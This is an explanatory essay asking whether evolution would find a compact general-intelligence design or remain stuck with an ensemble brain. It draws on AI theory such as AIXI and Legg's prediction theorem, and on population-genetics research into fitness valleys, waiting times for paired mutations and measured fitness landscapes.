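# Would evolution produce a compact general intelligence? Local optima, interdependent mutations and what the human brain can tell us

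## What is a compact general intelligence, and what is an ensemble?

General intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. A person can learn to cook, mend a pump, argue a case in court and play the cello. Researchers have long disagreed about what produces that breadth. It may come mostly from a single general process that can be applied to whatever problem arises, or from many narrow mechanisms, each good at one kind of problem, together with some means of choosing among them and combining their results. The usual evidence is the human brain. But evolution built the brain through small inherited changes to the brains of earlier animals, and that process may never reach some good designs. The brain's layout may therefore reflect the route evolution took as much as what is possible.

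A definition of general intelligence by its breadth does not specify what mechanisms produce it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses much the same definition and denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity.

### Two designs

The terms "compact" and "ensemble" come from *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay by DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. By "compact" DragonGod mostly means "non-composite". A compact architecture therefore uses one general process to handle the problems a creature faces. In an ensemble architecture, general competence comes from combining many narrow mechanisms, whether the creature inherits or learns them.

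DragonGod defines intelligence with a phrase from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "efficient cross-domain optimisation". Optimisation here means finding the actions or answers that score well against some goal, and "cross-domain" rules out a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. "Efficient" rules out random guessing, which would otherwise trivially count as a compact general intelligence because it eventually solves any problem with a finite number of candidate answers. Finding a name in a sorted list of a million takes about twenty looks if you keep halving the list, and hundreds of thousands if you guess.

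DragonGod's definition also requires a process to be universal only over the problems that occur in the real world, or even just most of them or the important ones. No method could succeed at every conceivable problem, because the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The compact hypothesis is that processes meeting this definition exist and that general intelligence uses them. The ensemble hypothesis is that non-composite processes are hopelessly inefficient, not general enough, or nonexistent, so anything with broad competence has to combine narrow optimisers. One optimiser may handle several kinds of problem, and several optimisers may work on the same kind.

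The two hypotheses imply different amounts of transfer between subjects. If one process does all the predicting, improving it for one subject should improve predictions about many others, whereas if prediction is a bundle of separate skills, each subject has to be learned more or less afresh. DragonGod was interested in how fast AI systems could improve, which would depend heavily on this difference.

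### Compact does not mean short

DragonGod warns against reading "compact" as "having a short description", using the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes the whole agent in one line of mathematics.

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It isn't given a model of its world, so it treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world responds. It discards each program that contradicts what it has seen so far. A surviving program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then looks ahead through every possible course of actions and responses to the end of its lifetime, and takes the action with the highest weighted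 average of total reward.

DragonGod says that AIXI is not compact, even if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a thing) might appear to be low. The essay does not explain why. The likely reason is that AIXI's one-line definition uses infinitely many programs, each a complete model of a possible world, and AIXI's skill in any particular world comes from the few programs that fit it. This conclusion is disputable, because the programs are models, not optimisers, and AIXI handles every problem with the same averaging and search, which sounds rather like one general process.

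AIXI fails DragonGod's definition in any case, because it is not efficient. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI is incomputable. Algorithms can approximate it from below, but the computation that brute-force versions need for each further step in intelligence grows very rapidly. No brain could be an AIXI, but the example is useful because it separates the length of a design's description from the number of its working parts.

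A predictor that a computer can run cannot be both short and general in a certain sense. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip its answers, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, and one much shorter than n bits must fail on a sequence of complexity below n bits.

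The theorem does not prove that general minds must be ensembles, because it concerns length, and a long program need not divide into narrow specialists. It also covers *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including spoilers that we have no reason to expect in nature. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn to predict some sequences far more complex than itself, such as an arbitrarily long random string that repeats for ever. How much a general mind must have built in depends on which regularities its world contains.

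### Three kinds of agent

A commenter on DragonGod's essay objected that there are three possible kinds of agent, not two. A "simple" agent applies one process to every task and needs no internal adaptation. A "universally adaptable" agent needs special-purpose processes for particular kinds of task, but can generate them on the fly. An "ensemble specialized" agent already has its special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them. If each played the board game Go for the first time, the simple agent would use the same process it uses for everything else. The adaptable agent would play badly at first, then build processes for Go. The specialised agent would keep playing badly because it could only use the processes it already had, perhaps including one for chess.

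DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about the universally adaptable agent. DragonGod had not considered a fixed set of specialists a candidate for general intelligence, because the world contains too many kinds of problem to have a specialist for each. The essay describes "selecting" narrow optimisers from the set of all possible ones, but DragonGod meant this as a mathematical convenience and expected real minds to generate them.

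The commenter suggested that, for many purposes, the important distinction is between the specialised agent and the other two, since an adaptable agent that gets better at making specialists will make better specialists for everything. DragonGod granted that the process that makes specialists can improve, but thought the benefit would mostly be faster learning in new subjects rather than higher accuracy in all the old ones. The commenter also pointed out that even a simple agent that becomes strong at chess does so partly by learning about particular arrangements of chess pieces, which doesn't help it play Go. So when people practise one thing and fail to improve at another, the failure alone does not prove that their minds are ensembles.

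A later comment in the same thread places humans partway along a spectrum from adaptable to specialised. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. It recommends adaptability as a better target for AI research, a target close to the commenter's universally adaptable agent.

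### Three levels, and the case of reading

An agent that makes its own specialists is hard to classify because one process produces many mechanisms. It may look compact or not, depending on whether one examines the process or the mechanisms. A mind can be compact or an ensemble at three levels: the inherited design, which the genome specifies; the learning process, through which experience changes that design; and the adult mind that results.

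Reading is a case where the levels differ. Ventura (2014) points out in *Let's face it* that people invented reading only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for a brain system devoted to recognising written words to have evolved. Yet literate adults have something that looks very much like one. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) describe the visual word form area, a region specialised for strings of letters that every literate adult has. It sits among regions that deal with faces, places, objects and body parts. To see how it develops, the researchers scanned the brains of ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and throughout the first year of school.

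In the adult mind, reading looks like part of an ensemble, because a dedicated patch of cortex does a narrow job. But the inherited design has no part for reading. Some learning process turned tissue that had other uses into a reader's word detector. If the same process also produces the circuits that people develop for typing or playing the piano, then the process is compact even though its products are an ensemble.

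The example cannot establish that condition, and the inherited design is not a blank slate here. According to the "neuronal recycling" hypothesis, which *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* calls the dominant framework for such cases, a new skill develops in a circuit that already does something related and competes with the older function for space. The region did not evolve for reading, but Ventura lists properties that suit it to reading before a child has seen any letters, including a bias towards whatever is at the centre of gaze and relatively direct connections to the language areas.

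The distinction between levels matters because evolution shapes adult minds only through genes, which specify the inherited design, including the machinery that does the learning. Dedicated circuits in an adult brain are therefore weak evidence that evolution built an ensemble. The question is then whether evolution would have found a compact design if one were possible at one of these levels. DragonGod briefly raises the doubt that it would have, as a reason for caution about treating the human brain as evidence for the ensemble hypothesis.

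### How evolution can miss a better design

Two genes are enough to show how this could happen. Imagine an organism with one copy of each gene. The first gene comes in a version a and a version A, the second in a version b and a version B, and a mutation is a copying error that turns one version into the other. Fitness is average reproductive success, here measured against the common type. The numbers are invented:

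| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab (the common type) | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.99 |
| aB | 0.99 |
| AB | 1.05 |

Mutations A and B are interdependent because each is harmful alone but together they are beneficial. This is a form of epistasis, the term geneticists use when the effect of one gene depends on another.

Selection is the tendency of fitter types to leave more descendants and so become more common. In a population made up entirely of ab, suppose a mutation produces an Ab individual, whose descendants' expected share of the population shrinks by one per cent each generation. After a hundred generations, that share is about 37 per cent of what it was, and a lineage that began with one individual has almost certainly died out. The same happens to aB. Selection therefore removes each mutation before the other appears, even though the two together would be an improvement.

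The standard picture for this is a fitness landscape, which maps each possible genotype to its reproductive success. Genotypes that differ by one mutation are next to each other, and height represents fitness. The genotype ab is a local optimum because no single mutation improves it, although AB, two mutations away, is fitter. The less fit genotypes Ab and aB form a fitness valley between ab and AB. If they had a fitness of exactly 1.00, the valley would be a plateau. If either had a fitness of 1.01, ab would no longer be a local optimum, and selection would move the population to AB one mutation at a time.

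Selection is not the only force at work. Some individuals die young or have large families by luck, so the frequencies of gene versions wander from one generation to the next. This is drift, and it can occasionally carry a harmful mutation all the way to fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it. In an idealised population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, the chance that a single new mutation reaches fixation is approximately

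(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

a formula that goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Here s is the mutation's advantage, negative if it does harm. For the Ab mutant s is −0.01. With N = 100 its chance of fixation is about 1 in 300, roughly a third of what a mutation with no effect would have. With N = 1,000 the chance falls to about 1 in 24 billion. Small populations can blunder across a shallow valley that large ones will hardly ever cross in this way. Luck also works against good mutations: even in a large population, a lone AB individual with its five per cent advantage founds a lineage that dies out about nine times in ten.

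Drift is often stronger in a real population than in an idealised one of the same size, because numbers crash in bad years and a few parents may produce most of the young. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one does. It is often far smaller than the headcount.

A population can cross a fitness valley if the harmful mutation first spreads to the whole population. It can also cross if a descendant of the first mutant acquires the second mutation while the first is still rare, so that individuals with only the harmful mutation never become common. This is called stochastic tunnelling, and how long it takes depends on population size and mutation rates.

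In the case of minds, ab could be an animal whose brain is a serviceable ensemble, and AB an animal whose brain has a compact design. One of the changes between them weakens an old specialist, and the other supplies a general process that can take over its work. Either change alone might well make the animal worse off. This is only a possibility, and the toy example overstates its likelihood in two ways. First, a real genome has thousands of genes and so a vast number of neighbouring genotypes, any of which might offer a way up. Second, height on the map represents reproductive success, not intelligence. A compact brain that reasoned better but burned more energy or took longer to mature might be lower on the map than the ensemble it would replace. In that case, keeping the ensemble would not mean that evolution was stuck.

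The starting point matters too. Suppose an earlier environment had favoured A for an unrelated reason, so the whole population was already Ab when conditions changed to those in the table. The mutation to B would then be an improvement of about six per cent, and selection could take the population to the better design in one step, with no valley to cross. Biologists call this path dependence, meaning that what can evolve next depends on which changes came earlier. Two populations living under identical conditions today could differ, one at ab and the other at AB, solely because of their histories.

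## How long must a population wait for mutations that pay only together?

When two mutations are interdependent, the second can arise after the first has spread through the whole population (fixation) or before it has (tunnelling). Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, calculated how long each route takes. Their example was gene regulation, in which a protein called a transcription factor turns a gene up or down by attaching to a short stretch of DNA called a binding site. In their model, the first mutation damages an existing site and the second creates a new one nearby. They adapted the mathematics from research on cancers that begin when a cell loses both copies of a protective gene.

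### Two routes across

People carry two copies of most genes, so N people have 2N copies of a given stretch of DNA. Let u1 be the chance per generation that a copy acquires the first mutation, and u2 the chance per generation that a copy with the first mutation acquires the second. Suppose for now that the first mutation is neutral, and that 2N is far below 1/u1, so many generations usually pass before the first mutation arises again.

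In a small population, a first mutation usually dies out or spreads to everyone before the second appears. First mutations arise at a rate of 2N·u1 per generation. A neutral one spreads to everyone with probability 1/(2N), because each of the 2N copies of the gene is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later copies. The product is u1, so the mean wait for a first mutation that will spread to everyone is 1/u1 generations, whatever the population size. The second mutation then follows comparatively quickly.

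Tunnelling is faster in a larger population because more first mutants arise. The number of copies in a first mutant's family is equally likely to rise or fall by one at each step, so its average stays at one, and the family reaches k copies before dying out with probability 1/k. A family that reaches k copies goes through roughly k² births and deaths before it dies out, and each birth gives the second mutation another chance to occur. When k is about 1/√u2, the family has about 1/u2 births, which is enough to make the second mutation likely. A family reaches that size with probability of about √u2. First mutants arise at a rate of 2N·u1 per generation, so successful families start at a rate of about 2N·u1·√u2 per generation, and the mean wait is about 1/(2N·u1·√u2) generations.

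Tunnelling doesn't require both mutations to strike the same copy at once, so its rate is proportional to the first mutation rate times √u2, not times u2. If u2 is 3.3 in a billion, √u2 is about 1 in 17,000, so waiting for both mutations to strike at once would take about 17,000 times as long as tunnelling.

| Size of population | Mean wait until the second mutation appears |
|---|---|
| 2N far below 1/√u2 | 1/u1 |
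| 2N close to 1/√u2 | 1/(α·u1) |
| 2N far above 1/√u2 but far below 1/u1 | 1/(2N·u1·√u2) |

In the borderline case both routes contribute. The number α, which is greater than 1, is the sum of γ^k/((k−1)!(k−1)!) over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, divided by the sum of γ^k/(k!(k−1)!) over the same values of k, where γ = (2N)²·u2.

The wait is longer if the first mutation is harmful. Let r be the first mutant's fitness relative to the normal type, and let ρ = (1 − r)/√u2. In populations large enough for tunnelling, the mean wait is 1/R times what it would be if the first mutation were neutral, where R = ½(√(ρ² + 4) − ρ). A fitness loss, 1 − r, much smaller than √u2 makes almost no difference. When the loss is much larger than √u2, the factor is roughly ρ, so doubling the loss roughly doubles the wait.

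### The human case

For humans, Durrett and Schmidt assumed an effective population size of 10,000, a generation time of 25 years and a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. A change to any of the binding site's ten letters damages it, so u1 is 10⁻⁷. To create the new site, one particular letter in a near-match must change to a specific one of the three alternatives, so u2 is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹.

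The borderline formula applies because the number of gene copies, 20,000, is close to 1/√u2, which is about 17,300. Here γ is about 1.33, the two sums are about 3.80 and 2.44, and α is about 1.55. The mean wait is therefore 1/(1.55 × 10⁻⁷), or about 6.4 million generations (160 million years).

Durrett and Schmidt ran 10,000 simulations with the same values and found a mean wait of 6.46 million generations, or 162 million years. The often-quoted figure of 216 million years comes from the large-population formula, whose assumptions do not quite hold here. Both figures are consistent with the "more than 100 million years" in the abstract of the published version.

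These waits end when the pair first appears in one individual, but a new mutation usually dies out even if it is useful. If the pair gives an advantage of 1 per cent, it survives about one time in a hundred, and the wait for a pair that survives is something like 280 million years. The wait does not grow a hundredfold because drift has usually fixed the first mutation by then, so only the second has to appear repeatedly.

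The wait is much longer when the first mutation is harmful (a valley) than when it is neutral (a plateau). A family with a 1 per cent disadvantage produces only about a hundred further copies before it dies out, so its chance of producing the second mutation is about 1 in 3 million instead of 1 in 17,000. With the human values, the mean wait for the pair to appear once is about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

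Fruit flies wait far less time. Durrett and Schmidt assumed an effective population size of 2.5 million and ten generations a year, and estimated that the pair of mutations would first appear after about 4,300 years. Their headline figure of a few million years is the time for the pair to become fixed in the population if the second mutation gives no advantage. If it gives an advantage of 1 in 10,000, fixation takes about 400,000 years. The paper's abstract therefore understates the difference between flies and humans. Flies have 250 times as many gene copies and pass through 250 generations in one human generation, and both shorten the wait. The calculation fits evidence that related fly species have gained and lost binding sites in the same stretch of regulatory DNA.

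### One pair, or any pair that would do

The human figure of 160 million years is for one pair of mutations specified in advance. If k pairs would each bring a benefit, and they arise independently and equally often, the wait for the first is shorter by a factor of k. With 10,000 such pairs, it falls to 16,000 years.

The 16,000-year wait is a long-run average for a population that already carries a stock of first mutations. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) warn in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that the long-run rate can greatly overstate the chance of an early crossing. A new family needs time to grow, so if the population began with none of the 10,000 first mutations, the average wait for the first pair would be about 120,000 years. That is still less than a thousandth of the wait for one named pair.

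The most important number in the argument is therefore how many pairs of mutations would work, which the formulas cannot give. The biology blog Sandwalk (2015) describes how Casey Luskin, an advocate of intelligent design, presented the figure of 100 million years as an admission by defenders of evolution. Intelligent design is the view that a purposeful designer explains some features of life better than natural selection does. The biochemist Michael Behe defends that view in *Reply to My Critics* (2001), and Durrett and Schmidt wrote partly to answer him.

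Behe based his argument on malaria parasites, estimating that resistance to the drug chloroquine, which he took to require at least two changes in one protein, arises about once in 10²⁰ parasites. He reached this figure from a trillion parasites in each infected person, a billion infected people, and ten origins of resistance in fifty years. He then applied the same odds to humans and concluded that a comparable mutation would take 10¹⁵ years. Durrett and Schmidt pointed out that this was about five million times longer than their own estimate, and that humans and malaria parasites have different mutation rates.

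Behe (2009), in *Waiting Longer for Two Mutations*, replied that their criticism was itself seriously flawed, and *Best of Behe* (2009), an article that the Discovery Institute published, gives the reply at greater length. He makes three corrections to their calculation, which together bring it close to 1 in 10²⁰:

- The mutation rate they used suited a ten-letter binding site, not particular changes in a protein. This makes a difference of about 30, and Durrett and Schmidt agreed.
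- The first mutation probably harms the parasite. If it leaves the parasite only a tenth as fit, the wait grows about ten-thousandfold. Their own formula supports the arithmetic, but the size of the harm is Behe's assumption. They left that question to biologists.
- While a near-match waits for its last letter, one of its correct letters may mutate. Behe puts this at a factor of about a hundred.

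Behe illustrates the third correction with a string of nine 1s and one 0, in which each digit flips about once in a hundred copyings. If a single string is copied repeatedly, another digit has usually flipped by the time the 0 becomes a 1. But in a population of a thousand such strings, about ten acquire the missing 1 in the first round of copying, and nine of those ten still have all their other digits intact. Durrett and Schmidt were right to reject this correction for large populations. It has more force in the human case, where a near-match might well decay over six million generations, though new near-matches would also arise.

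Durrett and Schmidt modelled one particular pair of mutations, and when the wait in humans came out too long, they appealed to a larger stretch of DNA in which the new site could appear. In *Reply to Michael Behe* (2009) they went further and pointed to at least 20,000 human genes, each with tens or hundreds of possible pairs. Behe's better objection is that nearly all possible pairs are useless. By his count, the malaria parasite's proteins have about 10¹² possible double changes, and only one combination is very effective against chloroquine.

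Durrett and Schmidt compared Behe's reasoning to newspaper reports about Evelyn Adams, who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. The reports put the odds at 17.1 trillion to one, which is right only if one names the winner and both dates beforehand. The chance that somebody wins the same lottery twice in a given year is about 1 in 200. Behe says the analogy does not apply to a parasite that needs particular changes in a particular protein, and for chloroquine resistance his objection is reasonable. But selection can favor a solution to any problem an organism has, so we cannot use the number of ways to resist one drug to infer how many useful pairs of mutations exist across a genome.

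The same disagreement appears in *The waiting time problem in a model hominin population* (Sanford, Brewer and colleagues, 2015). John Sanford argues for creation, and the paper ends by calling for "alternative models" of how biological information arises, citing a volume that he edited with Behe and others. The researchers simulated a population of 10,000 early humans with a generation of 20 years. Two adjacent DNA letters had to change to specified letters, and this raised fitness by 10 per cent only once both were in place. The pair took 84 million years on average to become fixed. Five specified letters took 2.3 billion years, and eight took 18.5 billion.

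Sanford and colleagues could not feasibly simulate millions of generations, so they raised the mutation rate 10,000-fold and multiplied the resulting times by 10,000. They acknowledge that this makes the waits too short, because the wait for two mutations grows more than proportionally as mutations become rarer. Durrett and Schmidt's borderline formula gives nearly two billion years for the same two letters. The simulation therefore does not exaggerate how hard its target is to hit, but the choice of target is doubtful because only these exact letters at this exact place count.

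Sanford and colleagues concede that ten equally good alternatives would cut the wait tenfold, to 8.4 million years, but say that only a vast number would remove the problem. By their figures, 84 alternatives would cut the wait to a million years. They also describe a study in which Behrens and Vingron got a wait of about 7,000 years by letting a new site arise near any of 20,000 genes. Sanford's group replies that a short string is unlikely to be useful almost anywhere in the genome. That seems fair as far as it goes, since most genes would gain nothing from a given site.

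Their most interesting example is that there may be many genetic routes to a smaller body but very few to the ability to do calculus. Selection, however, favoured any abilities that helped our ancestors find food or manage rivals, not calculus itself, and calculus may have been a by-product of some of those abilities. Similarly, for compact architectures we should count every pair of mutations that would move an ensemble brain some way towards a compact design and be beneficial immediately. That number must be smaller than the number of all useful pairs, but it could be zero or thousands.

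*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) compares evolution to guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. Guessing the entire word at once takes about K^L tries, or a million for ten letters of DNA. If selection keeps each correct letter as it appears, the number falls to about K·log L, or about nine. This assumes that each correct letter is useful by itself, so the argument explains why evolution is quick when every step helps, but not how a population acquires mutations that help only together.

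A population may also avoid the wait by taking a different route. Durrett and Schmidt found in earlier work that a new human binding site can arise by a single mutation in about 60,000 years, because many stretches of DNA are already close to a match. In *The Blind Locksmith Continued*, the biologist Joe Thornton, who reconstructs ancient proteins, argues that Behe ignores paths through neutral intermediates, which were enough to explain the new function of a hormone receptor that Thornton's group studied. Thornton adds that paths through mildly harmful intermediates are also possible under some conditions, though less likely.

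### Sex can help or prevent a crossing

In the calculations so far, the two mutations stay together once they are in the same copy. This is nearly true for two sites in one stretch of DNA. But sexual reproduction reshuffles parental DNA into new combinations in the offspring, a process called recombination. When the mutations are far apart, recombination can bring together a first mutation from one family and a second from another, so neither family has to produce both. It can also separate the pair in the next generation.

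Weissman and colleagues analysed both effects for a population with the four genotypes of the toy example, but allowed the single mutants to be neutral as well as harmful. Here s is the advantage of AB, and c (r in the paper) is the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes. Recombination mostly brings mutations together when c is well below s, and mostly separates them when c is well above s. The wait is usually shortest when c is about half of s.

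A numerical example shows why the switch happens. Suppose AB has an advantage of 5 per cent and the genes are on different chromosomes, so c is one half. While AB is rare, an AB individual almost always mates with ab, and recombination then separates A from B in half of the copies it would have passed on as AB. This loss is much larger than the 5 per cent advantage, so the combination disappears, though each mutation may survive separately.

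A can spread under those conditions only if enough of the population already has B. In the toy example, A raises fitness by 0.06 in individuals with B and lowers it by 0.01 in those without. A therefore raises fitness on average only if more than one individual in seven has B, and the same holds for B with respect to A. Both mutations have to reach a substantial frequency by drift while selection acts against them.

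Large populations hardly ever make this crossing. Weissman and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of the wait is roughly N·δ²/s, leaving out numerical factors, where N is the population size, δ is the fitness lost with each mutation alone and s is the fitness gained from the combination. If δ is 1 per cent and s is 5 per cent, the logarithm is about 20 in a population of 10,000, which means a wait of hundreds of millions of generations. In a population of 100,000 it is about 200, and the crossing will never happen in practice. In the tunnelling formula, by contrast, larger populations have shorter waits.

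The benefits of recombination are more modest. In one example, with 100 million individuals and single mutations that each reduced fitness by 5 in 100,000, the best rate of recombination made crossing the fitness valley about 20 times faster than in an asexual population, while frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower. When the single mutations are effectively neutral, recombination matters little, and the wait is close to that of an asexual population even for genes on different chromosomes.

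So a compact brain design would be especially hard to evolve if it needed changes to several unlinked genes and each change alone was noticeably harmful, but much easier if the changes were close together on a chromosome or almost harmless individually.

### Hidden variation supplies many combinations at once

A mutation may be harmful only under certain conditions. Genetic differences that ordinarily have little or no effect can accumulate, and some begin to have effects when conditions change. Geneticists call these differences cryptic variation. The best-known mechanism involves Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. In fruit flies, Hsp90 masks some of this variation, and when stress reduces its activity, various changes in body form appear. Biologists call a mechanism like this an evolutionary capacitor because it stores variation and then releases it.

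Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, modelled how hidden genetic variation affects the crossing of fitness valleys in a sexual population with free recombination, the least promising case. Selection against the mutations is weak while they are hidden, so they drift to higher frequencies than they could reach if exposed. A change in the environment then exposes them all to stronger selection. Most combinations are less fit than the original, but mutations that are common when the change comes may already have passed the frequency above which they help each other spread.

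The other advantage is the number of combinations. If the number of hidden sites has a Poisson distribution with mean m, which is the pattern of independent random events, the expected number of different sets of j sites is m^j/j!. (A preprint of the paper divides by j instead of j!, which counts too many sets when j is above 2.) With a mean of 100 hidden sites, the expected numbers are 5,000 pairs, about 167,000 triples and over 4 million sets of four. Wider valleys are harder to cross, but there are many more of them. Trotter and colleagues conclude that evolution could often acquire adaptations that need several mutations, even when every partial combination is harmful.

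This conclusion depends on how many combinations are adaptive. The model assumes that each one has a small probability of being adaptive, roughly the same for pairs, triples and larger sets. If that probability falls faster with set size than the number of combinations grows, the extra combinations do not help. This is Behe's objection again, and the model answers it only by assumption. The model does show that crossings need not be rare overall, even though each one is improbable.

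Experiments support the milder claim that hidden variation speeds up adaptation. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* describes work in which populations of RNA enzymes with a lot of hidden variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times faster than populations with little. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment that let mutations build up in a bacterial gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, then selected for green. The populations with hidden variation evolved the new colour more readily. However, single useful mutations within that variation could explain the faster adaptation, so neither result by itself shows that a population crossed a fitness valley.

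Chance differences between genetically identical individuals may also help. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) reports that this kind of noise can help a population cross a fitness valley faster, because a harmful genotype then doesn't harm every individual that carries it.

### Dividing the population

In his shifting balance theory, the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed that a species divided into many small, partly isolated groups could combine the strong genetic drift of small populations with the greater supply of mutations in a large one. Drift would take a few groups across a fitness valley, and selection would then move them up to the new peak. Those groups would grow and send out migrants, which would spread the new combination of mutations to the other groups.

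Biologists have argued about its importance for decades. The difficulty is that the groups must be isolated enough for a harmful or neutral mutation to take over one of them, but exchange enough migrants for the eventual improvement to spread to the others. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, worked out when both conditions can hold. They studied asexual populations and left out several elements of Wright's theory, including the growth of successful groups and the extinction and refounding of others. Even so, migration alone can speed up crossing substantially. At best, the whole population crosses as fast as its quickest group. With D groups, that takes on average 1/D of the time a single group would take.

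Dividing a population helps only if each group is small enough for the first mutation to become fixed there before the second appears. If the groups are large enough to cross by tunnelling, dividing the population doesn't help, because tunnelling depends on the total number of individuals, which stays the same.

With the human figures, splitting the 20,000 gene copies into ten isolated groups of 2,000 shortens the wait from 160 million years to about 29 million. A neutral first mutation takes over one of the groups after about 1 million generations, instead of 10 million in the undivided population, and the second appears there some 150,000 generations later. But the group has to keep the first mutation for those 150,000 generations, nearly 4 million years. Gene copies from immigrants would probably replace it unless fewer than about one arrived every 75 generations, and neighbouring groups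 of primates mix far more than that.

Bitbol and Schwab report that in laboratory tests, some divided populations adapted faster than undivided ones and others did not. Durrett and Schmidt thought that subdivision and swings in population size would probably shorten the waits they had calculated, but they saw no way to work out by how much.

These waiting times also assume that evolution doesn't first find another improvement, a single mutation that leads uphill in a different direction. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2015) treats such a mutation as a time limit. In a small population, once the mutation survives the first few generations, when it could easily be lost by chance, it soon replaces the original type, so the valley crossing must start before then. In a large population the limit is less abrupt, because the original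 type declines gradually, leaving fewer and fewer individuals in which the first step across the valley could occur. An ensemble brain with many small improvements still available might therefore keep acquiring them and never stay the same long enough for a compact design to evolve.

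## How often is evolution stuck on a local optimum?

Long waits for interdependent mutations would matter most if a population ran out of single mutations that help. To check this, biologists have to compare a genotype's fitness with that of every neighbour, meaning every genotype that differs from it by one letter. This is feasible for one version of a gene, because a gene of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 neighbours. But the gene's whole landscape has 4^1000 possible versions, which is too many to map, so researchers build and test every combination of a few mutations.

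### Measured landscapes

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. Together, the mutations make bacteria tens of thousands of times more resistant to the drug cefotaxime. They could arise in 5! = 120 orders. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance each one gave. Only 18 of the 120 orders increased resistance at every step, and the researchers calculated that half of all evolving populations would follow one of the two to four most likely orders.

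One of the mutations, M182T, has no measurable benefit by itself. It makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. Another, G238S, makes the enzyme much better at destroying cefotaxime but less stable. Once G238S is present, adding M182T raises resistance about 23-fold, so selection can favour M182T as a later step but not as the first.

No population would get stuck on this landscape, because every combination except the best has at least one neighbour with higher resistance. The landscape has a single peak and few routes to it. However, Weinreich and colleagues chose these mutations because biologists already knew they worked well together.

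*Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (De Visser, Park and Krug, 2008) used mutations in the mould *Aspergillus niger* that had no such history. Researchers had picked them only because they were easy to detect, and each was harmful alone. Two sets of five mutations that shared four gave two landscapes of 32 genotypes each, one with four peaks and the other with three. Only three of the seven peaks remain after the strictest statistical correction. Simulated populations always got stuck on lower peaks, but some later escaped by producing genotypes with several new mutations. Sex mostly made escape harder because recombination broke up those genotypes.

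A landscape of five mutations, where each genotype has only five neighbours, may be too small to be representative. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a far larger one in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters in the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters have 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations. They grew bacteria carrying nearly all of these variants in the drug and used DNA sequencing to see which became more common.

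About 93 per cent of the variants had an enzyme that did not work, so the researchers analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 genotypes, made up of working variants and the non-working ones next to them. It had 514 peaks, most of them less fit than the natural gene. The researchers classed 74 as high peaks, which gave at least a hundred times the natural gene's resistance. They then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random genotype and accepting beneficial mutations one at a time until no more were available. Although only 14 per cent of the peaks were high, 76.5 per cent of the populations reached one.

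Populations usually reach a high peak because far more genotypes have an uphill route to a high peak than to a low one. The typical high peak could be reached from 69 per cent of all genotypes, but the typical low peak from only 28 genotypes in total. In a more realistic simulation, in which competing mutants could coexist, a similar share of populations (73.1 per cent) reached a high peak, usually within 10,000 generations.

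Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the analysis and asked whether other landscapes were as easy to climb. They compared six landscapes, counting the top 14 per cent of peaks in each as high. Between 32.4 and 96.9 per cent of populations reached a high peak, depending on the landscape, compared with about 25 per cent on a landscape where every genotype's fitness is an independent random number.

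Li and Zhang also corrected a claim that the DHFR landscape has about as many peaks as a random one. It has between 9 and 35 per cent as many, depending on the method of comparison. They then simulated landscapes in which fitness falls steadily with distance from one best genotype, apart from random bumps. When these had as many peaks as the real landscapes, populations reached the high peaks about as often as in the real landscapes, or more often. So the DHFR result is roughly what one should expect from a moderately bumpy landscape with an overall slope.

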